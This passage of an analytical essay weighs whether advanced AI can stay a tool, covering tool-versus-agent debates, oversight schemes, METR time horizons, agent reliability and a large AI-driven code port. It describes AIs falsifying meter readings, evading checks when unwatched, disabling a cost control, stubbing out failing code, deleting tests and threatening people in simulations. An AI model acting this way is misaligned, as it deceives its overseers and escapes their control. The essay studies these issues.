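| Driverless car | High within its area | Strong, but the passenger chooses the destination | None, with the same proviso |
| Computer worm (a program that spreads itself between computers) | Almost complete after release | Weak if it only repeats a fixed method | None on most views |
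| Ox | Low in the yoke, higher in a field | Strong for food, water and safety | Yes, on all three views |
| Corporation | High, though people make its decisions | Strong: it changes its methods to keep making a profit | Disputed: it maintains itself but feels nothing |
| Coding agent that works for a day | High for that day, within its permissions | Strong while the task lasts | Doubtful |
| Supposed superintelligence | Depends on what people allow and what it can take | Depends on its design and training | Unknown |

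The worm is autonomous but has hardly any goal. A chess engine that analyses one position and then waits has a clear goal but very little autonomy. The kitten asleep against its mother has interests but is not autonomous, and a patient under anaesthetic has interests but pursues no goal. The driverless car is autonomous and has a goal, but it has no interests, because it gains nothing by arriving.

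A tool can have interests without becoming a rival. An ox has a life of its own and would rather eat grass than pull a plough, yet farmers have used oxen for ploughing for thousands of years. They could do so because oxen are bad at planning and can be fenced in. A superintelligence is hard to classify because it is defined as far exceeding people in ability, which does not tell us how autonomous or goal-directed it is, or whether it has interests.

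### What competing with humanity requires

Jack Clark's newsletter Import AI (2023) recommended Buterin's essay and quoted two of its warnings close together, one about a new apex species and the other about civilisations where humans take a back seat. The first warning requires an account of agency because the new species would itself be the competitor, whereas a civilisation could outperform its rivals by relying on AI with no goals of its own.

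Suppose a company puts an AI in charge of a data centre and tells it to keep the machines as busy as possible. The machines need river water for cooling, and a town downstream needs the same water. If the AI uses less water as soon as the company tells it to, the AI is the company's tool and the town's dispute is with the company. But if the AI falsifies its meter readings so that it can keep using as much water, the company is in competition with the AI too.

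The example suggests a test similar to the one for the thermostat, in which Kenton and colleagues change the effects of a system's actions and see whether its behaviour changes. To find out whether a system is a competitor, one would change what the people responsible for it want and see whether it complies or works around them. An AI competes with humanity as a whole, not just one company, if nobody's instructions would stop it and its goals conflict with what people need.

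To become a rival to humans, an AI must have goals that outlast a single task. A coding agent might cause damage while it works, but its goal normally ends once the program runs correctly. The AI's goals must also conflict with human ones. An AI that wanted only to find larger prime numbers, and wanted no more computing power than one old laptop, could pursue that goal for a century without harming anyone. Instrumental convergence is supposed to explain why even harmless-sounding goals would often lead to conflict, but as Gallow and Thorstad argued, it does not guarantee that they will.

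Kasirzadeh and Gabriel rate a system's efficacy, meaning its ability to affect its environment, from E.0 to E.5. The rating combines how much control the system has with the kind of environment it acts in. Complete control of a simulated world rates E.3, the same as limited control in the physical world. They rate AlphaGo E.1, Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools E.3 and a Waymo car E.4.

The car ranks highest because it moves two tonnes of metal among pedestrians. The scale is therefore useful for judging the risk of accidents, but it is a poor measure of how seriously a system could compete with people, since the car can only drive. A system that acted only by persuading people could be a much more serious competitor, because people can supply the money, machines and access it lacks.

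The AI also needs enough autonomy to act on its goals. It could not act on them if a person had to approve every step and understood what each step was for. But it does not need full autonomy at the start if it can get around the rules or persuade someone to relax them.

This list does not include consciousness. Suppose two AIs behave identically, but only one has feelings. Both would falsify the meter readings, and the company would need the same inspections and the same off switch for each. Knowing which one had feelings might change how the company ought to treat them, but the effect on the town's water supply would be the same.

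Someone might object that only beings with interests can compete, because competitors must stand to gain or lose something. A river that floods a village is not competing with the villagers for the land, because the river has no stake in who has it. On this view, if an AI has no stake in anything, then a disaster it causes is an industrial accident, however large, and it is a confusion to call AI a new apex species. The work of Barandiaran and colleagues supports this objection, since on their account the AI would have no norm of its own by which it could win or lose.

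The objector may be right about the ordinary meaning of "compete". But industrial accidents and earthquakes do not respond to the precautions people take against them, whereas an AI that was working around its owners might, for example by waiting until no one was checking on it. Goal-directedness makes defending against such an AI a different kind of problem from building a stronger wall, because the AI could adapt to the defences. Whether to call the result competition or a very unusual accident makes little difference to d/acc, which is mainly about what defences people should build.

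The objection is more useful as a claim about how likely conflict is. A living thing always has at least one lasting goal, staying alive. An AI without needs may have none, so anyone who expects it to have lasting goals has to explain where they would come from. They might come from its training, from an instruction with no end date or from instrumental convergence, but whether they do depends on the particular system. The absence of interests is therefore some reason to expect less conflict, though it does not rule it out.

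Interests matter more directly to what people would lose if AI displaced them. Jezos and bayeslord's indifference to biological life makes most sense if AI successors could have lives that go well or badly. If interests require consciousness and the successors were not conscious, humanity would have given way to machines that were of no value to anyone, including themselves. Buterin would presumably object to either outcome, since he was unhappy even with the Culture.

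The AI exception therefore requires capable systems that would keep pursuing goals that conflict with people's, even after people tried to redirect them. It does not require AI to be a form of life or a mind in any rich sense. Buterin's later warning against "self-sustaining intelligent life" describes a related but different property. A solar-powered weather station that repaired itself could run for decades without threatening anybody, and an AI that constantly depended on the electricity grid could still work against the people who supplied its power.

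## Whether advanced AI can be kept as a tool

Buterin advises developers to build tools rather than highly autonomous agents. If they could all follow this advice, people could use very capable AI without worrying that it would pursue lasting goals against them. The advice depends on tools remaining tools as they become more capable and useful. By 2012, people concerned with AI safety were already arguing about whether they would, but no AI was capable enough to test it.

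### AI that only displays its answer

Holden Karnofsky, then a co-director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, made the case for tools in a critique of the Singularity Institute, a charity that hoped to work out how to build a safe superintelligent agent. His example was Google Maps, which scores possible routes on things like distance and traffic and displays the best one. A driver who dislikes the route can change the settings or ignore it. Google Maps plans routes far better than Karnofsky can, but it has nothing to gain by tricking him.

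Karnofsky described tools and agents as programs that both start by calculating, from a fixed set of data, which action would most increase some quantity. A tool then displays that action, its likely consequences and the alternatives, whereas an agent carries the action out. Wherever programmers can separate the two steps, they can choose whether to build a tool or an agent. Karnofsky thought this would probably hold even for an AI far more intelligent than people, and that such a tool might help people work out how to make agents safe.

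Some people objected that a planner needs to gather information, which is already a form of action. Karnofsky answered that a tool could recommend gathering more data and leave the decision to people. People could then let the system skip any approvals they had found unnecessary. This is sensible engineering, but a tool could gradually become an agent as people remove approvals.

### Plans that nobody can check

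In *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2012) defended the institute, where he worked. He argued that much of the danger comes from searching for a good plan, which both tools and agents do. A general planner could not examine every possible plan, so it would have to use shortcuts. The plan it found would depend on those shortcuts as well as on what the user wanted, and the user might not be able to tell. When a chess computer recommends a pawn move, the full reason is a tree of billions of positions. If a planner recommended a DNA sequence for a protein that cures cancer, biologists might have to trust its prediction that the protein would fold correctly.

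Designers might respond by rewarding reports that people understand and that turn out to be accurate. Yudkowsky borrowed an example from a commenter to show how this could go wrong. A patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The system replies that he will certainly die soon. He kills himself in despair, and the disease is gone at no cost. The prediction is accurate, and the system has only displayed text.

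The example depends on the system choosing its words for their effect on the reader. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), the engineer K. Eric Drexler argued that designers can avoid this by having a system estimate what would happen if the client took each action, without scoring it on what the client ends up doing. Suppose a treatment cures 80% of those who take it, and half of patients agree to it after reading an honest description, so 40% of all patients are cured. A description that hides the side effects persuades 95% of patients, which raises the share cured to 76%, so a system scored on cures would learn to hide the side effects. If the system were instead scored on how accurately it predicts the treatment's effect on those who take it, misleading patients would not raise its score, because the correct answer is 80% however many agree to the treatment.

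Drexler's distinction answers the example, but somebody has to train the system that way. He conceded that competition may favour AI with "perversely appealing messages". The distinction also doesn't help people verify a plan. In mathematics, a proof checker can easily confirm a proof without relying on the AI that wrote it, but there is no equivalent for a military strategy.

### Why people replace tools with agents

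Karnofsky also thought tools were the natural way for AI to develop, since practically all software can run as a tool. Yudkowsky replied that people notice the programs that wait for their approval and overlook those that act without it. A car's stability control, for example, activates without the driver's approval.

The essayist Gwern, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, developed this into an economic argument. A traveller would rather be driven somewhere than given good directions. Human approval also limits how much a faster AI can help. If human oversight takes up half the time of each trading decision, even an infinitely fast program would only double the speed. Human involvement doesn't always improve the result, either. In advanced chess, where people and programs play as a team, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the program to check for blunders. Later the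 programs did most of the playing, and people contributed a lot by choosing among their suggestions. By about 2007, teams were increasingly losing because of human mistakes, including clicking on the wrong square.

Gwern also argues that agents learn better than tools. A researcher comparing several drugs can learn more by assigning extra patients to the comparisons that are still unclear than by fixing the size of every group in advance. Similarly, an AI that can choose what to study, which experiment to run or how long to think should outperform one that can't. An agent can also choose to only answer questions, so in principle it need never do worse than a tool.

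But Gwern counts many things as actions, from a neural network focusing on part of a photograph to a drone attack. Language models already make choices of the first kind, and a chatbot still waits for the next message. The argument about learning therefore shows that a good tool will make many choices internally, but not that it needs a bank account or permission to run overnight. Experiments are a harder case because stored data cannot answer every question, although a tool could design the experiments for people to carry out. The economic argument is the more serious objection to Buterin's advice, since it would hold even if agents were no more intelligent than tools.

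### Many services in place of one agent

Drexler thought people could automate nearly every task without building one agent to do them all. In his model, called comprehensive AI services, developers build a system for a particular task, test it and release a stable version. They then pool what they learn from all the copies in use to build the next version, so the released system does not need to be able to redesign itself.

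Drexler's main example is translation. Knowledge of psychology, history and chemistry would improve a translation program, but the program would still take in one text, return another and finish. AI research is also a collection of tasks, so AI services could speed up the development of further services while people guided and monitored the process. Drexler treats agents as one kind of product among many, with limited jobs.

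Drexler also saw little competitive reason to hand strategic decisions to AI. A company can gain from faster coding and design while its directors still decide what business to be in. This narrows Gwern's argument, but it applies less to trading or war, where important decisions may have to be made in seconds. Drexler acknowledged that advanced AI services could make dangerous agents easier to build, and that researchers needed to study how to stop a collection of services from behaving like an agent.

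After language models had shown that one system could handle many tasks, Drexler, in *The Open Agency Model*, adapted his proposal to large projects such as building a factory:

1. People describe the goal and the budget, and several generative models propose different plans, most of which people will discard.
2. Other models criticise and compare the plans, and people choose one with their help.
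3. Separate agents carry out parts of the plan, each with its own schedule and budget.
4. Independent monitors check the results, and people revise the plan.

Buterin has suggested something similar for dividing money among open-source projects, describing AI as the engine and humans as the steering wheel. Human jurors compare a small random sample of projects, competing AI models estimate the remaining comparisons, and the final answer uses the mixture of models that best matches the jurors' comparisons.

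In Drexler's scheme, the planner has to write its plan down for other systems to read, which makes a secret plan harder to carry out. But he allows the same very capable model to fill every role, and copies of one model may share the same blind spots. One reader doubted that such an arrangement could react quickly enough to defeat a hostile agent. Another estimated that running 10 to 20 models to check one another would take 10 to 20 times the hardware, and thought customers would pay for this where they were accountable for mistakes. A single cheap agent would be more attractive for plenty of other work.

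The programmer David Dalrymple, known as davidad, had already outlined a more ambitious version. davidad, in *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*, relied on mathematical proof as well as on separate roles:

1. AI services help scientists write a mathematical model of the world that people can understand and review. Where the science is uncertain, the model includes a range of possibilities.
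2. Other services help representatives of the public express, in terms of the model, what they want and what must not happen.
3. A planning system searches for a policy, which specifies what to do in each situation. A checker tries to prove that the policy is very likely to meet the safety conditions across the whole range of possibilities.
4. The representatives review the policy and decide whether to deploy it.
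5. The policy runs for a limited period, handing short tasks to other systems.

davidad suggested that this period might last decades. A system that manages important affairs for decades is an agent on any ordinary definition, so the proof, and not its status as a tool, would have to keep people safe. The proof would apply to the real world only as far as the model did. A commenter sympathetic to the plan also noted that finding a suitable policy might be nearly as hard as building and aligning a general AI in the first place. davidad expected that if any of his assumptions proved false, people would find out before deployment, and the result would be a flop instead of a catastrophe. By 2024 he considered the draft largely outdated and had moved on to a successor programme, Safeguarded AI.

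### Bengio's Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern deep learning, wants to build advanced AI that is intelligent but has no goals. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "Scientist AI" that explains what it observes without trying to change it. One part of the system generates theories that could explain the data. The other calculates how likely an answer is to be correct, weighting every theory by how well the data support it.

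Suppose an AI agent proposes changing how a city treats its water, and the city asks the Scientist AI how likely the change is to hurt someone. The chance is 0.1% under a theory with 90% of the support and 30% under a rival theory with the other 10%. The Scientist AI reports 0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.3, or about 3%. If the city will accept no more than 1%, software blocks the change, even though the risk is only 0.1% under the leading theory. Bengio and colleagues call this use of the system a guardrail. They also want the system to help scientists and support research on safer AI.

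Even a pure predictor can influence events. A forecast that one candidate will win an election might persuade people to vote for that candidate, making the forecast come true. Bengio and colleagues suggest asking the predictor instead about an imagined world in which it does not exist or has no effect on anything.

Bengio now directs research at LawZero, a non-profit developing the system. In January 2026 he told Fortune (2026) that this work had raised his optimism "by a big margin". That July his team published a mathematical safety case, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026). LawZero's announcement, *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), describes two features of the training. The system learns to distinguish "someone claimed X" from "X is true", so that it explains what people write without adopting their aims. The training also never rewards a prediction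 for its consequences in the world, much as Drexler recommended for advice. To cause serious harm, the predictor would have to mislead people in a coordinated way across many answers. The training would not encourage this and would penalise the inaccuracy.

The safety case depends on assumptions that the team has proposed experiments to test. It covers only hidden goals in the predictor, not deliberate misuse, isolated honest mistakes or agents that people build on top of the system. The critique *Some Thoughts on Bengio’s Scientist AI* predicts that the system will run into the same alignment failures as agents.

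LawZero says agency depends on affordances (the actions open to a system), goal-directedness and intelligence, and it aims to limit the first two. But its researchers are also working on extensions that can take actions. A guardrail could make an agent much safer, but the combined system would still be an agent, and its operator could raise the permitted risk from, say, 1% to 5% if a competitor's agent was getting more done.

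### From drafting emails to running the correspondence

An email assistant shows how a useful tool can become an agent without anyone setting out to build one. Suppose a manager answers 100 emails a day and spends a minute reading each one, three minutes writing the reply and a minute checking it. That takes 500 minutes. The assistant then develops in three stages:

| Stage | The manager's work | What happens if she leaves for a week |
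|---|---|---|
| It drafts replies | Reads every email and checks every draft: 200 minutes a day | Nothing goes out |
| It sends replies | Reads and checks one exchange in 20: 10 minutes a day | Replies keep going out |
| It runs the correspondence | Sets aims, such as a lower price from a supplier, and reads a summary | It starts new exchanges and changes its approach when one fails |

At the first stage the assistant is a tool, because nothing happens unless the manager sends the draft. It could still mislead her, for instance if its developers trained it to write whatever users approve fastest. At the second stage it keeps working when she stops directing it, so it is an agent, although each reply is a small and separate job. Unlike an ordinary out-of-office message, which also goes out without her, the assistant chooses what to say. At the third stage it has an aim that outlasts any single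 email. This brings it much closer to the kind of system Buterin fears, since it could start treating her later instructions as obstacles to a good deal.

Commercial pressure remains at least as strong from one stage to the next. Having the assistant write drafts saves the manager 300 minutes. The manager spends the remaining 200 minutes reading and checking, so better drafts could not save much more, but removing most of the checks saves another 190. By the third stage, competition matters more than time saved, since a supplier whose assistant negotiates at midnight may win an order while the manager of a more cautious competitor is asleep.

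In the comments on Karnofsky's critique, *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, a system administrator described doing much the same thing at work. He would write a program that answered a question and, once it did so reliably, let it act with as little human input as possible. He had learned to do this safely only through long experience and many errors, and the programs still surprised him.

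So far, the market has developed partly as each side predicted. In *Can we evaluate the tool versus agent AGI prediction*, a forum discussion from before agents were common, one contributor judged both camps fairly wrong because AI had become much more general than the supporters of tools expected but was still "extremely non-agentic". Karnofsky was therefore right that general ability does not require agency. Developers added agency afterwards, as Gwern would have predicted. In early 2025 Bengio and colleagues wrote that the leading companies were focusing on general-purpose agents, and by 2026 people were letting agents trade with their money and send their messages. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) cites software in which several agents work together for hours or days.

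This is good evidence that people want AI to finish jobs for them, but weaker evidence that they want it to work unsupervised. Many users grant an agent only certain permissions, and some of the investment reflects what companies hope to sell. Still, a developer who sold only tools would give up a large and growing market.

If the market favours agents, keeping AI as a tool probably requires rules. The physicist Anthony Aguirre proposed some in his 2025 essay *Keep the Future Human*. He would let developers build systems that have one or two of three properties (high autonomy, high generality and high intelligence), but not all three. A driverless car has autonomy without generality, and a chatbot that proves theorems can be general and intelligent but act only when asked. Aguirre wanted strict liability and limits on computing power to discourage systems that combine all three.

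His proposal would preserve most of what Drexler and Bengio want from AI, and it is less restrictive than a ban on agents. But autonomy is easier to add than generality or intelligence. A customer can put a general and intelligent model in a loop, give it a password and leave it running. The rules would therefore have to cover what people do with a model as well as how developers train it, and they would be very hard to enforce once anyone could download the model.

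### Spending caps and human confirmation

Buterin has also considered how people should limit the agents they use. In *AI With Us, Not Without Us*, Buterin (2026) wanted AI to be a bicycle for the mind, not a car in which the passenger falls asleep. He warned against giving an agent a private key, the secret code that controls a cryptocurrency account, because something on the internet might trick the agent even if its only instruction was to pay for coffee. He recommended deciding which actions an agent may take alone and which need confirmation from a person or possibly an independent AI model.

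A spending cap limits how much money an agent can lose. If the agent has its own account with $20 in it, a thief who tricks it can take at most $20 from that account. But the cap does not change what the agent is trying to do or how long it runs, and an agent with an empty account could still email a confidential contract to a competitor. An agent with a spending cap still makes decisions, like an employee with a low limit on the company card, so it is a supervised agent rather than a tool.

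Requiring confirmation can keep a system a tool, provided that the person confirming understands each step and is free to refuse. The manager who reads every draft is still in charge of her own correspondence. If she approves 100 drafts in ten minutes, she has six seconds for each and is directing the assistant in name only. Gwern described similar pressure on the pilots who oversee military drones and saw them turning into rubber stamps. If the system asks for confirmation only on rare and important steps, people have time to think, but it acts alone in between, which again makes it a supervised agent.

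Some recent theories treat limits as part of agency. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* presents the central problem as controlling goal-directed behaviour "under bounded resources and authority". In *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026), a system that drifts outside its mandate can lose its agency. This usage is odd for anyone worried about rogue AI, since the rogue would no longer count as an agent. But both accounts fit the employee with the company card, who is an agent despite having limited authority.

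How well limits on a supervised agent work depends a lot on who enforces them. A bank can refuse a payment whatever the agent does, but an instruction not to overspend works only if the agent follows it. In the experiment by Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues, the agent had enough access to disable the cost control that was about to stop its work. A limit that the agent cannot change offers protection whether the agent has bad goals or a thief has tricked it, at least until the agent persuades somebody to raise the limit.

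## Autonomy in the AI agents of 2024 to 2026

Limits on an agent matter more the longer it works between human checks. That interval depends partly on how much the agent can do without help, which has grown quickly since 2024. This growth is evidence that agents have become more autonomous, but not that they have lasting goals or interests of their own, since an agent could work alone for days without either.

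### METR's time horizon

The best-known measure comes from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems and introduced the 50% time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). An AI's time horizon is the length of task that it completes half the time, where a task's length is the time a human expert needs for it. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* sets out the method:

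1. METR pays professionals in software, machine learning or computer security to do each task as quickly as they can. The length of the task is the average (the geometric mean) of the successful times.
2. The AI agent attempts each task six times. A program scores the results, and reviewers check suspicious runs for cheating.
3. METR fits a logistic curve, which has the shape of a flattened S, to predict the agent's chance of success from the length of the task.
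4. The time horizon is the length at which the curve passes through 50%.

OpenAI's GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes, according to tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*. A logistic curve through those two points puts the chance of success on a task that takes an expert t minutes at about 1 / (1 + (t/137)^0.815). GPT-5 should complete 89% of ten-minute tasks but 26% of tasks that take an eight-hour day. Extrapolating the curve to a 99% success rate gives a horizon of about half a minute, but METR does not publish 99% horizons because measuring them accurately would require many more very short tasks.

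The estimates have risen steeply:

| Model | Date of estimate | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Early 2025 | 50 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 1 hour 32 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Late 2025 | 4 hours 49 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | November 2026 | About a working week |

*AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) gives the last figure, crediting The Information, and adds that the horizon has been doubling every 3.6 months. The table is roughly consistent with that rate, since 40 hours is about four doublings from GPT-5's horizon and METR's estimates were 15 months apart. For the period before Claude 3.7 Sonnet, published doubling times range from four to seven months. Working backwards at those rates gives a horizon of between 6 and 15 minutes for the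 best models of early 2024.

### What the time horizon leaves out

The name is misleading, because METR describes the time horizon as a measure of difficulty, not of how long an agent runs. METR notes that agents are typically several times faster than people at the tasks they complete. If an agent works four times as fast as an expert, a task that takes the expert 40 hours takes the agent ten. An agent may also run for much longer than its time horizon by doing many small tasks in a row. METR would count a thousand separate one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times.

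The tasks are also tidier than most work. Each has clear instructions and a result that a program can score, and the experts used for comparison are new to the project. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and that their performance dropped substantially when METR judged their work as a whole.

METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added longer and more open-ended tasks, some of which called for judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reported that models designed new tests of AI for METR's researchers, who found none of them useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Epoch AI, another research organisation, tried six models on tasks from its own work. Hong (2026) reported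 in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none met the standard Epoch expects of employees, even though two of them led its index of AI capabilities.

*Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long people need for each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 12-hour horizon could really be anywhere from 5 to 28 hours.

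Fithian (2026) found in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that tasks hardly get harder for AI as their length rises from 2 to 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. This makes some of the progress of 2024 less impressive than it looked, but it does not affect the later progress in the same way, because every horizon in the table is longer than 30 minutes.

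The trend is much better established than any single number in the table, and the longest horizons are the least certain. In May 2026 METR warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable because it had too few tasks of that length. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that METR also found that at least 16% of the runs its software had scored as successes on tasks longer than eight hours were illegitimate.

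### Reliability

Few people would leave an agent alone with important work if it failed half the time. Metavert gives METR's time horizon estimates for the best public models of early 2026 as about 12 hours at 50% success but only about an hour and a half at 80%. The two horizons have grown at similar rates, so the ratio between them has stayed roughly constant.

Even a high success rate leaves out much of what an employer would want to know about a worker. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, tried to measure the rest. Their group includes Arvind Narayanan, and they released a first version in February 2026. Drawing on the way engineers judge aircraft and nuclear reactors, they divided reliability into four dimensions:

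- Consistency: the agent gets the same result when it repeats a task.
- Robustness: it copes with reworded instructions, changed data formats and faulty tools.
- Predictability: its confidence matches how often it succeeds, and is lower on the tasks that it fails.
- Safety: when something goes wrong, the damage is limited.

The researchers tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two sets of tasks. The first was 165 tasks from GAIA, a test for general assistants in which agents browse the web and work with files. The second came from τ-bench, which simulates customer service and has agents change airline bookings and issue refunds. The researchers used 26 of its 50 airline tasks because earlier researchers had found errors in the other 24. Each agent attempted every task five times. The researchers also reworded the instructions, made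 tools fail at random and asked each agent how confident it was in its result.

Narayanan said in *What will be left for us to work on?* that accuracy rose dramatically over those two years, while reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points. The agents became moderately more reliable on τ-bench and hardly more reliable on GAIA, where the tasks are more open-ended. Most of them recovered well from a broken tool, but many did worse when the request was reworded. On GAIA, newer models estimated their overall success rate more accurately but were no better at identifying which tasks they had failed. They broke fewer rules on τ-bench, where wrong charges and refunds remained the most common violation.

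Kapoor and Narayanan have a stake in this result, because slow progress in reliability would help explain why AI is spreading as gradually as they predicted. Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan said in an accompanying post, *New Paper*, that they had settled on their metrics before running the experiments so that their expectations would not influence the choice. They also listed ways they could be wrong. For instance, if reliability kept rising in a straight line, agents would be perfectly reliable within three years. They doubt that it will, because they expect going from 99% to 99.9% to be about as hard as going from 90% to 99%. The study covers only two benchmarks, and its newest models, such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, are older than GPT-6 Astra.

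### Two meanings of 70% accuracy

Suppose two agents each complete 70% of their tasks. The first always succeeds at the same seven tasks out of ten and always fails at the other three, while the second has a 70% chance of success each time it attempts any task.

Rabanser and colleagues distinguish the two agents by their consistency, which they define as (2p − 1)² for a task that an agent completes with probability p. The first agent has p = 1 on some tasks and p = 0 on the others, so it scores 1 on every task. The second has p = 0.7 on every task, so it scores (1.4 − 1)² = 0.16. An office could learn which seven tasks the first agent can do and let it do them alone, but it could not trust the second agent with any task. If a job required five tasks in a row, the second agent would complete it about 17% of the time (0.7⁵).

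Narayanan calls the second kind of agent "pretty useless from a deployment perspective". That is true when the work is hard to check, but when a program can check each result, the second agent is better because it can keep trying until it passes, while the first would still fail at the same three tasks. If the second agent's attempts are independent, the chance that it fails a task three times in a row is 0.3³, or about 3%.

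Real agents fall between these extremes. METR found that on tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third and had mixed results on the rest. Automatic checking and repeated attempts would help most on the tasks with mixed results.

### The Bun port

Bun, a program for running and building JavaScript software, has more than 22 million downloads a month. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, wanted to move its 535,000 lines of code from the programming language Zig to Rust, which prevents many of the memory errors that made Bun crash. In May 2026, AI agents did this in 11 days under his supervision. Sumner (2026) estimated in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year.

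Sumner is not a neutral source. He works for Anthropic, which had bought Bun five months earlier, and he used a pre-release version of Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5. But the new code passed all of Bun's existing tests, and Anthropic has used it in its coding agent since June.

At the peak, 64 copies of Claude worked at once. One copy wrote each change, two looked for faults in it, and another applied the corrections. The reviewing copies received only the change, without the reasoning behind it. Together the agents wrote up to 1,300 lines a minute, far more than a person could read. The port cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices and introduced 19 known faults, all of which the team has since fixed.

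Sumner still did a good part of the engineering in the project, which Willison (2026) called "an extremely sophisticated piece of agentic engineering". He spent about three hours working out translation rules with Claude, then tried them on three of the 1,448 files before starting on the rest. Within minutes the agents were interfering with one another's work, so he had Claude change their instructions. Later, when some functions would not compile, the agents began replacing them with empty placeholders, and he told the reviewing agents to reject such workarounds. He monitored the process for most of the 11 days and decided when to merge the result into Bun.

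The port was far too large a job for an AI, judging by any time horizon, but Sumner had split it into many moderate tasks. Three engineers work roughly 6,000 hours in a year, which comes to only about four hours for each of the 1,448 files. Some of the work was harder to divide because the translated files had to function together, and at one stage they produced about 16,000 compiler errors. The agents could still sort the errors into groups and work on them in parallel. They also used Bun's tests, which make more than a million separate checks, to determine when to try again.

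The agents were probably at level A.3 on Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's autonomy scale, since they needed a person only for critical decisions. That is no higher than the level of the much weaker Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools. Autonomy by this measure had not necessarily increased, but a person's occasional decisions now directed far more work.

### Agents that browse, email and buy

Consumer agents such as OpenAI's Dots and Meta's Muse browse the web, send emails and buy things for people who will not spend days supervising them. Their tasks are usually much easier than rewriting Bun, but the results are harder to check. No test suite can determine whether an email was tactful or whether a traveller would have preferred a later flight. The agent also cannot always fix a mistake by trying again, because the email has already been sent and a second booking costs money.

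Small error rates add up when an agent acts often. An agent that takes 20 actions a day and gets 99% of them right makes a mistake about every five days. At 99.9%, it makes one about every seven weeks. Rabanser and colleagues think that agents working alone where the stakes are high need a success rate between 99.9% and 99.999% before unpredictable failures stop mattering, and they do not expect agents based on language models to reach that range on current trends. Many people will reasonably accept a lower rate for low-stakes tasks such as ordering groceries, but the stakes depend on which accounts a user connects. OpenAI's earlier agent, Operator, once made a purchase without the user's confirmation.

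Narayanan says that, for now, an agent can have only two of three properties: it can be general-purpose, work in high-stakes situations and run automatically. A coding assistant can be general and work on important software because a programmer reviews what it writes. A shopping agent can be general and automatic if its owner gives it little to spend. People may still choose arrangements that don't work well, and someone in a hurry may well give an unreliable agent full access to their email.

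### How long agents work alone

Time horizons and reliability scores measure what an agent can do alone. They come from test runs in which nobody intervenes, so they cannot measure how much people let an agent do alone. A direct measure of that would be the time between human instructions, together with the number of actions that took effect in between.

In one project, according to Sumner's records, the agents saved 306 sets of changes between two and three in the morning on 6 May. In their busiest hour, later that morning, they saved 695, or about one every five seconds. It is unclear from the records whether Sumner was awake during the earlier hour, but nobody could have reviewed changes at the later pace. For long stretches, the agents were supervised the way a factory manager supervises a production line, by watching for signs of trouble and changing the process.

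Sumner's agents are hard to describe as tools, because they kept working between his interventions and decided many details that he never saw. Buterin can fairly cite the port as an example of AI moving away from the mecha suit. Yet Sumner chose the task, wrote the rules and could have stopped the work at any point, so Narayanan can just as fairly cite it as a case in which the machine does most of the work while the person "remains in control".

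Both can be right because they describe different decisions. The agents had a great deal of freedom in how they translated the code, but they did not decide whether Bun's users would receive it. The port is therefore strong evidence that AI can act without step-by-step human direction, but it gives no reason to think the agents would have resisted if Sumner had cancelled the project.

Stopping them would have been easy partly because nothing they wrote reached Bun's users until he merged it. If they had done bad work while he slept, he could have deleted it in the morning. An agent that answers emails might run for only a minute, but it can send a confidential file to the wrong person before its owner can react. Buterin's idea of feedback distance captures this difference better than running time does, because the important factor is how much an agent can do irreversibly.

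## Evidence on whether AI systems have goals of their own

Jarred Sumner's agents worked on the job he gave them, and nothing suggests they had any other goal. Other AI models have lied, threatened people in simulated companies and broken into real computers. Such behaviour can have causes other than an AI's own goals, though observers often treat it as proof that AI already has them.

Suppose a programmer asks an agent to make a program pass its tests, and the agent deletes the tests. Someone could explain this in any of four ways:

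- The agent was carrying out the task by means that the programmer did not want.
- Training had rewarded the agent for passing tests, and it now aims at whatever a grader would reward, even when the user wants something else.
- The agent has a stable preference, perhaps for avoiding failure, that it would also act on in very different situations.
- The agent has interests, so failing the tests would be bad for it.

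The programmer can check some of these explanations by changing the situation, for example by telling the agent that the tests have to stay. An agent that only wanted to finish the task should then leave them alone, while one that wanted a grader's approval might look for a less obvious way to cheat. But no experiment of this kind could show that failure was bad for the agent.

### Assigned tasks and unwanted means

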